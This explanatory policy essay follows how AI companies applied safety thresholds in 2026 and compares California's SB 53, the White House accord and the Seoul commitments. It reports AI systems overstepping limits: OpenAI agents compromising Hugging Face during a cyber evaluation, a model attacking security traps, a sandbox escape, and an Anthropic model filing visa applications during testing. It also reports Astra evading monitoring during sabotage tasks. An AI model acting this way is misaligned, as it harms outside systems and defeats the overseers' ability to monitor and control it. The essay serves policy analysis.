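### OpenAI reaches its "Critical" threshold

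Most frameworks use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", which require a company to respond in a certain way if a model reaches a certain capability. Amazon, for example, has thresholds for weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Microsoft requires further review and mitigation for models it rates as high or critical risk.

The clearest test of such a commitment came in August and September 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. At the next level, "Critical", it must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

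For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

- It can find unknown flaws, and build working attacks on them, in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This was the right response to uncertainty about a threshold.

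On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Its evidence included Astra's perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the answers to that test might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

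OpenAI had to guard against attackers misusing Astra and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI agents had already taken such actions during a cyber evaluation, when they compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI afterwards paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

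Astra's safeguards were better than Sol's. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also built traps into very hard tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra did so in none.

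OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported it would.

OpenAI followed the procedure in paragraphs II to IV quite closely. It had a threshold, noticed that a model was near it, slowed down, added safeguards and published its reasons. On 28 September it halted the rollout of another new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Critics of voluntary pledges might have expected much less in 2024.

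The weak point is OpenAI's decision to release the model. The company judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it did not define "sufficiently" with a number. A refusal rate of 91.5 percent means the model did not refuse about one request in twelve. Other defences, such as filters and account monitoring, may have stopped most of these, but an outsider could not calculate the remaining risk from what OpenAI published.

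However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes do so while carrying out sabotage tasks. The evidence came largely from adversarial tests of this kind, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But OpenAI relied on monitoring as one of its defences, and evasion of human oversight was one of the two severe risks that ministers described at Seoul.

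### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's framework has a very different threshold, for AI that could greatly speed up AI research itself. On 10 November 2026, the company said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one.

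Capabilities could improve faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards. Stopping a release would do little about this danger, because the models do the research inside the company.

METR had examined the same question with access to Anthropic's internal data. On 5 November it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The companies had only loosely promised this kind of outside check at Seoul. It worked here, since METR contradicted Anthropic's own assessment shortly before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. However, the public could not fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most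 informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster.

By then, Anthropic's framework had become less strict about what should happen after a threshold was met. In February 2026, TIME reported that the company had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Under the new policy, it would delay development if it both considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued. The company does not appear to have announced a pause after meeting the threshold in November. It had released its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5.2, the day before the filing.

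The February change is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, in which the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic, which had scored highest in the SaferAI study, explained its decision publicly, as the commitments require. If even Anthropic would not promise to stop unilaterally, the promise to stop was probably always the one companies were most likely to abandon under competition.

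### Federal monitoring and California's SB 53

No federal agency appears to have publicly tracked whether American companies kept the Seoul commitments. Researchers and nonprofits tracked and scored compliance instead. CAISI tested models but did not report whether their developers had followed their own frameworks. The executive order of June 2026 did not fill this gap. It gave officials no authority to approve or block a model's launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted.

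California went further with a state law known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's revoked order, but most of its duties, including the framework, apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

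Several of these duties are firmer versions of the Seoul promises:

- A company must describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights.
- When it makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- It must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, which would have settled much of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro.
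- It must cover risks from its own internal use of models, as well as from public release.

The law also defines the risk, which the companies and ministers at Seoul did not do. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition covers both of the ministers' examples of severe risk, as well as cyberattacks, which they left out.

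A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues pointed out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A specific framework is easier to violate than a vague one. In the biological-weapons example, a company that published a limit of 30 and released a model that scored 38 with its safeguards on would clearly risk a fine, while a company that had promised only to keep risk "acceptable" would have a much better defence. The law could therefore encourage companies to put less in their frameworks, unless customers or the state press them to be precise.

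The fine is also small for companies of this size. It is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum at which the law requires a framework. The larger change is that a public official can demand an explanation and take the company to court. European law creates a similar incentive, because developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code that requires a framework.

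California law requires a company to state its thresholds, but the company still decides where to set them and when its safeguards are good enough.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the executives agreed the text, but neither company signed.

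The idea came from industry. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and then circulated a draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped to gather support. The accord is less than 400 words long, as AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) noted. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

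1. Companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also make sure that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
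4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people.

The original text had no timetable. Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026) reported on 4 October, in *Trump unveils AI task force*, that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. The task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It told laboratories to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

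In early December, the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters story as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the full list. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

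### How the accord compares with the Seoul commitments

Five of the six companies, counting SpaceX in place of xAI, were among the original signatories at Seoul, and the sixth, Nvidia, joined in 2025. The pledges overlap much less than the lists of companies do.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Sixteen companies from six countries, later twenty | Six American companies and the president |
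| Thresholds | Each company sets and publishes its own | None |
| If safeguards are not enough | In the extreme, no development or deployment | The company fixes the problem |
| Outside checks | Companies consider outside tests and explain the role of outsiders, "if at all" | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Checks inside the company | Roles, responsibilities and resources | A safety team and a board committee |
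| Government's role | Advice and information, "as appropriate" | A task force that meets the companies and announces deadlines |
| Penalties | None | None |
| Future law | No mention | Codifying the steps "may make sense" over time |

The accord is stronger than the Seoul commitments on outside checks and on governance, where the SaferAI study found the largest gap between what companies did and what they could easily do. A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date is also simple to verify. The American government is more closely involved too, since Trump signed the accord himself, while Biden's officials never directly endorsed the Seoul commitments.

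The accord is weaker on the hardest question, which is when a company should stop. Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". In the biological-weapons example, the auditor could confirm that the filter blocks what the company designed it to block and that staff ran their tests properly. The auditor would have no reason to object if the company had decided that a score of 60 was fine, or had never set a limit.

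The two sets of pledges would work much better together, because published thresholds give auditors something definite to check and audits make the thresholds harder for companies to ignore. All six companies, again counting SpaceX in place of xAI, signed both and had frameworks by the end of 2025, so they could combine the two, but the accord does not require it. The outcome will depend on whom the companies hire, how much the auditors may see and whether anyone outside the companies' boards reads their reports.

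Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". On the same day, he promised never to "stifle" AI. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

Critics repeated the objections they had made after Seoul. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. He expected the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineer also at Southern California, was more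 favourable and thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

Pascal's point about the race is the strongest, given what happened to Anthropic's promise to stop. An auditor can tell a board that a model is dangerous, but the board will know that a competitor may release a similar one next month. Six leading developers signed the accord together, so they could have reduced this pressure by agreeing on a common limit. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and it leaves room for such a limit later. For now, each company can set its own limit or have none.
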